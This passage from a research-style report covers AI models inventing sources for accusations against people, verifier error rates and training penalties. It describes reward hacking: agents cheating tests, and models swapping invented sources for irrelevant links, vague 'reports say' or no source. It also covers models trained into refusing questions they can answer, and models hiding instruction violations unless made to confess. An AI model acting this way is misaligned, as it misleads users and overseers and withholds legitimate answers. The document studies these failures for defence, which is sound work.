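Most tools for finding invented sources handle academic references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of these tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or otherwise faulty.

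| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two tools that caught nearly all the faulty references also flagged about half of the real ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the real ones, so its warnings did not help tell them apart in this sample. The sample is small and comes from only three documents. These tools are also of little use for checking accusations, because the databases they rely on index scholarly work and not local news.

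Legal tools come closer to the kind of checking that accusations need. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real court briefs and planted five kinds of error in half of them, then added a set of case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal and web searches, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were right. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often lack page numbers. Some of the agents' apparent false alarms exposed more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves.

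*GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that checks each claim in a legal answer. On 131 claims where two human annotators agreed, it caught 87.5% of those that needed attention, and 80.2% of its warnings were justified. It was much worse at identifying the problem, matching the annotators' exact verdict less than half the time. It labelled 35 claims as citing the wrong source, and the annotators gave 15 of them the same label. A tool like this can help prioritise which accusations a person checks, but the person should decide whether the source is invented or is real but doesn't support the accusation.

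For a program, checking whether an article supports a claim seems much easier than finding the right article, at least for news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared sentences from news summaries with the article they summarised, and 94% of its 880 verdicts matched human labels. The verifier in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared claims with the pages Google had cited for them. It matched the human label on 98 of 100 and was too lenient on the other two.

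Verifiers can agree on most citations and still disagree about which ones are bad. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three verifiers on 300 citations, most of which were sound. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 83% to 92% of the citations, but only 27% to 30% of their flags fell on citations that both had flagged. Researchers should therefore ask for a verifier's accuracy on bad citations separately, since overall accuracy mostly reflects the good ones.

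None of these tests used accusations against private people. *NewsBench* covers political news, but its score for source quality does not yet penalize invented sources.

### What the November 2026 study learned about its tools

The study of 12 model checkpoints described earlier classified 40,840 citations. Naboulsi first looked them up in five databases, then gave the unconfirmed ones to a language model that could search the web. In a blind check of 50 citations, the databases alone agreed with human labels 46% of the time, and adding the model raised agreement to 96%.

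The databases did badly because they could not distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one they don't cover. The 96% score is only eight percentage points above the 88% that a program would have scored by calling every citation real, since 44 of the 50 were real.

Naboulsi then labelled a harder sample of 150 citations, which included many more invented ones. The system's accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. It caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of those it classified as invented were. When the searching model disagreed with the databases and classified a citation as real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it classified one as invented, it was right 48 times out of 60, so it usually erred by classifying real citations as invented.

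The weakest part of the verification was that the searching model skipped citations the databases had confirmed, because only 4.3% of those confirmations had proved wrong in an earlier phase of the study. In the new sample, 8 of 20 were wrong. Naboulsi had the model recheck 6,852 confirmed citations, and 29.5% failed. Among answers with citations, the recheck raised the share containing an invented one from 50.6% to 56.3%. A verifier that works on one set of models may therefore fail on the next, so each new set needs its own hand-checked sample.

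The searching model's limited access to sources also affected the results. In at least 24% of the rechecked cases it could not settle, its explanation mentioned a blocked page. It also had no access to the case-law database. It settled about half of the legal citations after a single lookup and called 90% of those real, perhaps because it found the case name without confirming the volume and page. The study had the model check only whether each source existed, not whether it supported the claim. Naboulsi labelled both samples alone, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed.

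### Verdicts that shift during the run

The searching model's verdicts changed while it was working through the citations. Naboulsi divided the run into three stretches:

| Stretch | Citations | Checked with no recorded effort | Called real | Called invented | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
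| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of models, questions and prompts was nearly the same throughout, so the verifier must have changed. It searched less in the second stretch. In the third it searched as much as at the start, yet it still labeled about half of the citations as invented. Naboulsi could not establish why.

To make the verdicts comparable, Naboulsi had the model judge 500 of the same citations again with identical instructions. About one in six verdicts changed. Among citations from the first stretch, 29 moved from "unverifiable" to "invented" and only 3 moved the other way. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they defined a citation as invented if no matching work appeared anywhere on the web and as unverifiable if three searches were inconclusive. A citation for which three searches found nothing could fit either definition.

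The shift probably did not create the study's main results, because every stretch contained a similar mix of prompts and training stages. Tests found no clear difference in its effect across prompts or stages, though they could have missed a small one. If researchers had checked all the harmless claims before the accusations, a 12-point rise in "invented" verdicts would have looked just like clustering.

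Researchers can guard against this in three ways. They can shuffle accusations and harmless claims together before checking them. They can include the same 50 hand-checked citations in every batch and stop if the verdicts on those change. They can also record when each verdict was made, which Naboulsi's records did not show.

### Correcting the measured rate

If researchers know how often the verifier errs, they can estimate the true rate of invention from the measured one. Let r be the true rate, s the share of inventions the verifier catches, and f the share of real sources it wrongly flags. The share it flags, p, is then:

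p = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives:

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. Suppose a verifier flags 40% of the sources it checks, and that it catches 78% of invented sources and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. The true rate of invented sources is then (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.78 − 0.10) = 0.44, or 44%.

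The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Naboulsi's figures for the harder sample imply about 16 false alarms among 77 citations that were not invented, or 21%. At that rate, a measured 40% corresponds to a true rate of only 33%. The sample was chosen to include many difficult citations, so 21% may be too high for ordinary answers. At a false-alarm rate of about 15%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the measured 40% is correct.

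Both error rates come from a limited number of hand-checked sources, which adds uncertainty. Leaving out small adjustments, the standard error of r given by Lee and colleagues is the square root of:

[p(1 − p)/n + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of sources the verifier judged, m₁ is the number of hand-checked invented sources, and m₀ is the number of hand-checked real sources. With n = 1,000 and 75 hand-checked sources of each kind, the 44% has a 95% interval of about ±9 points. Running the verifier on a million sources would narrow that only to about ±8 points, so the money is better spent on more hand checks.

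*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports an example from medical answers in Google's AI Overviews. A verifier classified 47.1% of statements as supported by the cited pages (interval 46.1% to 48.2%). Correcting this estimate with 100 hand-checked statements raised it to 56.7% (interval 45.3% to 68.6%). The uncorrected figure was probably too low, despite its narrow interval.

The error rates must also use the same unit as the measured rate, so a rate per answer needs error rates measured on whole answers. If the verifier wrongly flags 10% of real sources, an answer with three real sources has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of at least one false alarm.

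### Correcting two groups

Comparing accusations with harmless claims requires separate verifier error rates for each. Suppose 30% of the sources in both groups are invented, and the verifier catches 78% of those. Because crime stories are harder to find, it also wrongly flags 20% of the real sources behind accusations, compared with 10% of those behind harmless claims. It will flag 37.4% of all sources for accusations and 30.4% for harmless claims, a 7-point gap even though the true rates are equal. Correcting both figures with the 10% false-alarm rate gives 40.3% and 30%, which widens the gap to about 10 points. The gap grows because the formula divides it by 0.68, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

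Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can happen with real data. On a set of biology questions, one AI grader had an s − f of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each group and distrusting any correction when s − f is small or differs between the groups.

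Correcting each group separately takes more hand-checking. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a comparison with 48 hand-checked answers in each group, in which the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points. For the matched experiment proposed earlier, it may be simpler for people to check every flagged source and a random sample of those that passed. The sample is needed because checking only the flagged sources would remove false alarms but miss any invented sources that passed.

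### Testing on real people

To limit harm to real people, the matched experiment uses fictional names and, where possible, volunteers. Fictional names alone can't show what happens when a model half-recognises a name. Volunteers should see example questions, including the worst ones, before they agree to take part, and should be able to withdraw and have their answers deleted.

Researchers should not publish the raw answers, even labelled as false. Bing repeated the accusation against Turley while citing an article in which he denied it. Removing the name may not be enough if the answer also gives the person's employer, town and age. Researchers can publish the question templates, the coding rules, the counts and the verifier's error rates, and let other researchers inspect the answers under an agreement. Topaz and colleagues withheld their models' full outputs over a milder concern, that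 the outputs could identify published papers containing invented references.

During the test, the researchers should use accounts whose conversations the developer does not train on and should not create public links to conversations, which search engines might index. If a model makes a damaging false claim about a real person, they should report it privately to the developer.

The test should also include true accusations. Otherwise, a model that refuses every question about wrongdoing would get a perfect score, though it would be useless to a journalist checking a politician's record. Consider two models, each asked about 100 false accusations and 100 documented convictions (the numbers are made up):

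| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations: declined or corrected | 100 | 92 |
| False accusations: repeated with an invented source | 0 | 8 |
| Convictions: reported with a real source | 0 | 85 |
| Convictions: reported with an invented source | 0 | 5 |
| Convictions: declined or denied | 100 | 10 |

If the researchers counted only invented sources, Model A would rank first, with none to the other model's 13. The separate results for convictions show that Model A invented none because it never answered. Neither model is acceptable as it stands, because Model A doesn't answer and the other model has a serious fault, having invented eight sources for false accusations in 100 questions.

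For the convictions, researchers should choose public figures whose cases were widely covered and whose court records are open. They should check for successful appeals and pardons just before the test, and leave out old convictions that the law treats as spent.

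## Penalizing invented sources

A developer who has a verifier can use it in training to take points off an answer for each invented source. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the inventions the verifier misses, but if it is too large, the model will stop citing real articles too.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a citation that passes as real adds b to an answer's score, compared with the same answer without the citation. The verifier catches an invented source with probability c. When it does, the answer gets no credit for the citation and also pays a penalty L. On average, inventing a source earns:

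(1 − c)b − cL

This is below zero only if:

L > b(1 − c)/c

If the verifier catches half of all invented sources, the penalty must exceed b. If it catches 5%, the penalty must exceed 19b.

Taking away the credit for an invented source without a further penalty (L = 0) works only if the verifier catches every one. Naboulsi mentions a ranking of coding agents that, since August 2026, has given zero to attempts on one benchmark that it flags as reward hacking. An honest failure also scores zero, so an agent that can't solve a task still does better on average by cheating, as long as some cheating goes unnoticed. The same rule in training would still reward inventing sources.

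Verifiers also flag real sources by mistake. If this happens with probability f, citing a real source earns (1 − f)b − fL on average, which stays above zero only if L is less than b(1 − f)/f. A workable penalty therefore has to satisfy:

b(1 − c)/c < L < b(1 − f)/f

A penalty for invented sources can work only if the verifier is more likely to flag an invented source than a real one.

On the harder sample in Naboulsi's study, the verifier caught 78% of invented sources and wrongly flagged about 21% of real ones. If a source earns a reward of b when it isn't flagged and a penalty when it is, any penalty between about 0.28b and 3.8b makes invented sources lose reward on average and real ones gain it. With a penalty of b, for example, an invented source loses 0.56b on average and a real one gains 0.58b.

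The academic tool HalRef fails the test because it flagged 75% of real references but only 73% of faulty ones. The penalty must exceed 0.37b to remove the incentive to invent sources, but the incentive to cite real ones already disappears at 0.33b. A penalty of 0.35b would slightly reward invented sources and slightly punish real ones.

A model may also half remember a source without being sure that it exists. If q is the chance that it does, citing it pays when:

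q > [c − b/(b + L)] / (c − f)

With Naboulsi's figures, citing is worthwhile when q is above 49% if the penalty is b, and when q is above 93% if the penalty is 3b. Both penalties are within the limits, but the larger one would teach the model to leave out many real sources.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *Rate or Fate?* from a mathematical model of reinforcement learning with an unreliable verifier. In their model, the direction of learning depends on whether the verifier accepts good answers more often than bad ones. For citations, the difference between the two acceptance rates is (1 − f) − (1 − c), or c − f. To test the prediction, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the verifier's verdicts. Accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

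Their analysis also shows that any penalty has a limit, because this kind of training can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. If the model has never stored a headline, the most it can learn is to leave the source out or to search for it.

A verifier that is good enough on average can still fail on some kinds of source. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training with weak programming tests did not make wrong programs more common overall. But close to half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on predictable tasks. Similarly, a citation verifier could have c well above f overall but below f for small local newspapers, which would be the natural source for many accusations. Developers should measure both rates separately for accusations.

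### When training ignores the size of the penalty

Checking every source is expensive, so a developer might check a random 10%. With Naboulsi's rates, this lowers c to 7.8% and f to 2.1%, so the penalty has to be between about 12b and 47b. A penalty of 20b would work in theory, but the training method may not apply it.

A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers leave out the source and score 0, while the eighth cites an invented source and scores −20. The eighth answer's score becomes −2.65. A score of −1 would also have become −2.65, and if the verifier had missed the invention and given the answer +1, that would have become +2.65, so only the sign of the original score affects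 training. When inventions are this rare and the other answers score alike, training discourages them only if the verifier catches more than half of them, however large the penalty.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO can lose the size of the penalty for wrong answers under negative marking, in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. To get the highest expected score under this rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. But once most of the sampled responses are abstentions, GRPO behaves as if λ were 1, and the threshold drops to 50%. Methods that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keep the size of the penalty.

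Che and colleagues also found that negative marking can teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. On 500 of the easy questions, the model was right 94% to 97% of the time when it had to answer, but its median probability of answering them fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers switched off the reward for the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones.

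The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent this, because its effect weakens as the model gets closer to always refusing. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model refuses more, which looks like progress on the training curve.

Che and colleagues' solution is to have the model answer every question during training and estimate the chance that each answer is right. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate estimates, and software later hides answers with low estimates. In the same small model, the share of answers good enough to show rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. These experiments used short factual questions, and the estimates came from the model's internal activity, not its words.

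The model would name the best source it can find and estimate how likely that source is to exist, and the software would show only sources whose estimate is above a cut-off. The developer could set a higher cut-off for accusations without retraining the model.

### Should accusations carry a heavier penalty?

An invented article that supports a false bribery accusation can get someone fired, which is worse than the mostly wasted time caused by one that supports a false teaching award. This is a good reason to be stricter about accusations, but withholding documented wrongdoing also does harm, for example when a school is about to hire a treasurer with a fraud conviction.

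Let h be the harm from making a false accusation and w the loss from withholding a true one. If the accusation is true with probability q, making it does less damage on average than withholding it when:

q > h/(h + w)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a withheld true one, the model should make the accusation only when it is at least 90% likely to be true. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%.

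The same weights can score a finished model:

cost = h × false accusations made + w × documented cases withheld

The two made-up models from earlier each faced 100 false accusations and 100 documented convictions. Model A refused everything, so its penalty is 100w. Model B repeated 8 false accusations and withheld 10 convictions, so its penalty is 8h + 10w. Model B is better if h is less than about 11w.

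The mix of questions also matters. If 900 of every 1,000 questions about wrongdoing concerned real convictions, Model B would be better until h reached about 101w. Developers could estimate the mix from their logs. Choosing the ratio of h to w is a moral judgment, and developers should publish the ratio they use. A higher ratio for private people seems reasonable, since a senator has more ways to answer a false accusation than a school principal does.

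Simply raising the penalty for invented sources behind accusations could backfire, because crime stories are probably harder to verify. Suppose a citation earns a reward of b if it passes verification and a penalty if it is flagged. If the verifier wrongly flags 10% of real sources for harmless claims and 20% for accusations, citing a real source has a positive expected reward only when the penalty is below 9b for harmless claims and 4b for accusations. With a penalty of 5b, the model would learn to leave real articles out of true accusations.

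A single penalty for all claims can also fail. If raters demand a source for accusations, a citation might add 1.5 to an accusation's score and 0.6 to a harmless claim's. With c = 30%, inventing a source no longer raises the expected score once the penalty exceeds 3.5 for accusations and 1.4 for harmless claims. A penalty of 2 would remove the incentive only for harmless claims, so training could concentrate invented sources in accusations, which developers want to avoid.

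It therefore seems better to put the extra weight on the unsupported accusation itself, whether its source is invented, irrelevant or missing. The penalty for an invented source can then stay within the limits the verifier allows.

### Training on verified citations

The published experiments use factual questions and research tasks, not accusations, but they show how models respond to different rewards.

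*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined a reward for agents that search a collection of passages, answer a question and cite passages by their identifiers. This reward already penalised identifiers that did not exist. In tests on 593 questions, replacing a real citation with a nonexistent one never raised the score. When the researchers instead replaced it with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, the score stayed the same or rose in 4.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they chose the highest-scoring of up to eight replacements.

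A stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages reduced both figures to zero. At half that strength, 3.2% of the best replacements still worked. Adding several more penalties raised that share from zero to 3.4%, because replacing a citation could also remove another fault that had lowered the original answer's score.

Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of a model that differed only in this penalty. With the stronger penalty, the share of citations that were correct rose by 2.0 points, and unsupported citations fell by 1.7. But the model did not cite unretrieved passages any less often. It had little chance to learn not to, because only 18 of the 58,368 training answers had this fault. The same could happen with accusations, because the penalty will rarely apply to answers containing them unless some training questions are about little-known people and alleged crimes.

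In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that require several linked facts. A correct answer earned extra credit for each fact that the cited pages supported and that connected to the answer. On a set of questions with about ten facts each, a 30-billion-parameter model supported 6.2 facts before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 6.6 after training that also rewarded supported facts. The extra credit also improved accuracy on four search benchmarks by an average of 2.6 to 8.0 points, depending on the model's size and how much text it could process.

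Zhang and colleagues gave wrong answers no credit for their citations. When they did give credit, a smaller model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 24.7% to 14.0%. For the same reason, a false accusation should earn no credit for citing a real article.

### Giving credit for abstaining

The three-way reward in *TruthRL*, which scores abstaining above a wrong answer, worked better when the model could use retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues report that with these documents, the reward cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without them, correct answers fell slightly.

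*KARL* replaces the fixed score for abstaining with one that depends on what the model can do. The training software samples several answers to each question. If any of them is correct, abstaining costs a point. If none is, abstaining earns a point. In an early stage, some of the questions reward only correct answers, which keeps the model from giving up before it has learned to find them. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions:

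| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The fixed reward gave the fewest wrong answers, and KARL gave the most correct ones. Which is better depends on the ratio of h to w. The fixed reward had a much stronger effect on Qwen2.5 7B, which abstained on 83% of the questions. Its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

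The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives full credit for a correct answer or an open statement of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. A model could therefore earn a perfect score by never answering. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one benchmark and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the model keeps the answers it is confident about because doing so requires the least change in its behaviour. Che and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this behaviour when most questions are hard.

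*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a reward with separate parts for correct answers, citations that support them, and refusals when the documents contain no answer. This structure would suit questions about alleged wrongdoing, because a model could earn credit for reporting a documented conviction with its source and for declining to answer when the documents contain nothing relevant.

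### Training models to report their own inventions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them and what was uncertain. A separate scorer rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction without reporting it was 4.4%.

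Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honest reports can earn more reward than false ones even when the scorer is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it earns more reward by tricking them. A false report might also fool its scorer 50% of the time. But a report that shows exactly how the program tricks the tests is easy to write and verify, so it should be rewarded more often.

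In one experiment, the same weak scorer judged both the answers and the reports. The model learned to trick the scorer with its answers, while the reports became more accurate. However, the tasks involved counting words, and a wrong count is easy to confirm once someone points it out.

Invented sources are harder for a model to report. According to OpenAI, most of the missed faults occurred because the model was genuinely confused or had not recognised its mistake. A model without search could accurately report that it had looked nothing up, which would have corrected ChatGPT's claim of "further research" about R.R. It is less certain that the model could report which of its headlines exist. Naboulsi's probe found some information about this inside one model, but the model may not be able to put it into words.

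*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to report factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to report hidden objectives. Training models to report harmless references they invented might therefore also make them more likely to report sources they invented for accusations. Reporting an invented source doesn't prevent the invention, so software would have to check for a report and block the accusation before the user sees it.

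### Ways around a penalty

A penalty for invented sources can eliminate them without making anyone safer. The table shows a hypothetical model before training and five possible results of training. Each version answers questions about 100 false accusations and 100 documented convictions. The last five columns count the model's accusations, both true and false, by the source given.

| Version | False accusations made | Convictions reported | Supporting source | Invented source | Irrelevant real source | Unnamed "reports" | No source |
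|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 90 | 70 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Cites irrelevant pages | 40 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Writes "reports say" | 40 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Drops the source | 40 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improves | 5 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Anyone who counted only invented sources would give all five trained versions the same score.

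Checking whether a linked article covers both the person and the claim exposes links that are real but irrelevant. Before training begins, developers can also use Liu and colleagues' replacement test, which swaps a supporting article for an unrelated real one to see whether the score drops. If it doesn't, training would reward irrelevant links.

A page can also support a true statement that is irrelevant to the conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues stopped requiring supported facts to connect to the answer, the model received credit for unrelated facts, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Similarly, in an answer about a mayor and a bribe, well-sourced sentences about the mayor's election could raise the score. The verifier should therefore score the accusation separately from the rest of the answer.

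Models can also exploit a citation reward while citing only relevant sources. Zhang and colleagues count no more than 20 links per answer, so that an agent can't earn credit by citing a huge number of pages. *DR Tulu* describes copying retrieved text word for word, which makes every sentence match its source. Its training software compares several answers to the same question and writes new scoring rules against such tricks as they appear.

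Vague attribution is harder for a program to catch, because "reports say" contains nothing to look up. The coder should record every phrase that credits a claim to a source, and whether a reader could find the source from that description. A reader could find "the *Eastmere Courier* of 4 March 2019" but not "local media". If the share of unnamed sources rises while invented ones fall, the model has probably replaced invented sources with unnamed ones.

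Dropping the source may be the most likely response to this penalty, judging by Naboulsi's study. When the prompt gave models permission to be uncertain, they cited much less often but hardly ever declined to answer. Many apparently kept answering without citations. This is an improvement for an essay on medicine, since readers won't search for a paper that doesn't exist, but removing the source from a false accusation doesn't make it true. To detect this change, developers need to track the number of accusations per question and the share without a source.

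Questions about documented convictions will expose a model that refuses everything. The test should also include harmless questions about the same people, in case the model has learned to avoid names altogether. Developers should run these questions throughout training, because in Che and colleagues' experiment, waiting until step 100 would have been too late.

### Letting software handle the source

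Products can reduce invented sources without any change to the model. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built a system in which a model searches a computer science database and picks a paper, and ordinary software copies the reference from the database into a file. The model never writes the title, authors or date. Szeider tested three set-ups, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 104 vague descriptions of real papers:

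| Set-up | Fully correct | Wrong paper | Some details wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, model writes the reference | 28.2% | 18.6% | 6.7% |
| Database, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Database, software copies the reference | 82.7% | 15.7% | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the system found nothing or the reference was incomplete. With web search, the model sometimes changed an author's unfamiliar name to a more common one, which is especially dangerous in a story about a crime. Having software copy the references eliminated the incomplete ones but hardly changed how often the system chose the wrong paper, which was about one time in six in all three set-ups.

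A similar system for news could take the headline, date and link from a newspaper archive. It would prevent invented articles, but it could still attach a real article about a different Dana Holloway. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses the same restriction in training, where a small model can only choose a paper it has retrieved that is also in a scholarly index. Neither design stops a model from making up a quotation, so software should copy quotations from the article as well.

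If a model writes its own links, a program can test them before the user sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models their urlhealth tool and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 10% to 20% of the links remained unclassified. In preliminary tests with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the final links were still dead because the model kept generating addresses that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

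Having software remove a rejected link would be safer than leaving the decision to the model. If the link was the only support for an accusation, the software should remove the accusation too. Otherwise the product shows the accusation without a source, which is what a badly designed penalty trains a model to do.

### Blocking, correcting and withdrawing

A developer can also block a product from writing a particular name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including Jonathan Turley's. A block takes effect quickly and needs no training, but it affects everyone with the same name and hides accurate information about them. It may also fail if the user describes the person by job and town. Tests of a block should include such descriptions and questions about other people who share the name.

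A false accusation is hard to correct after a complaint because a model has no entry for each person that someone could edit. The developer can filter the claim, make the system search before it answers questions about that person, or retrain the model. Any of these fixes can fail when a question is worded differently. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews still contained false statements about him long after he sued.

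To check a correction, the developer should repeat the original question and many variations in new sessions. If none of n independent answers contains the accusation, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 clean answers, this limit is about 1%. At that rate, a product that answers the question 10,000 times a year would still make 100 false accusations, so ten clean answers are far too few. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test.

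Withdrawing a model works only if its developer still controls it. After the complaint about Gemma, Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office objected that outside developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications, which Google could not change. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of the testing before release.

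### Rules that a test can enforce

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under both, models should be honest and state uncertainty openly, which already rules out inventing a newspaper article. But a general rule has little effect if training rewards answers for appearing to be supported.

A more specific rule would be easier to enforce, such as "Accuse a named person only if the system has opened a source that states the accusation, and link to that source. If there is none, say so." A verifier can compare each answer with the log of pages the system opened, and researchers can count violations before and after training. OpenAI's self-reports could also use such a rule, since they begin by listing the instructions that the answer should have followed.

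The rule would prevent a model without search from mentioning even a famous conviction, however accurately it could recall the case. Developers could make an exception for widely documented cases, with a threshold based on the ratio of h to w. They would then have to test the exception on people the model has only partial information about, because that is where it is most likely to mistake a familiar name for reliable information.
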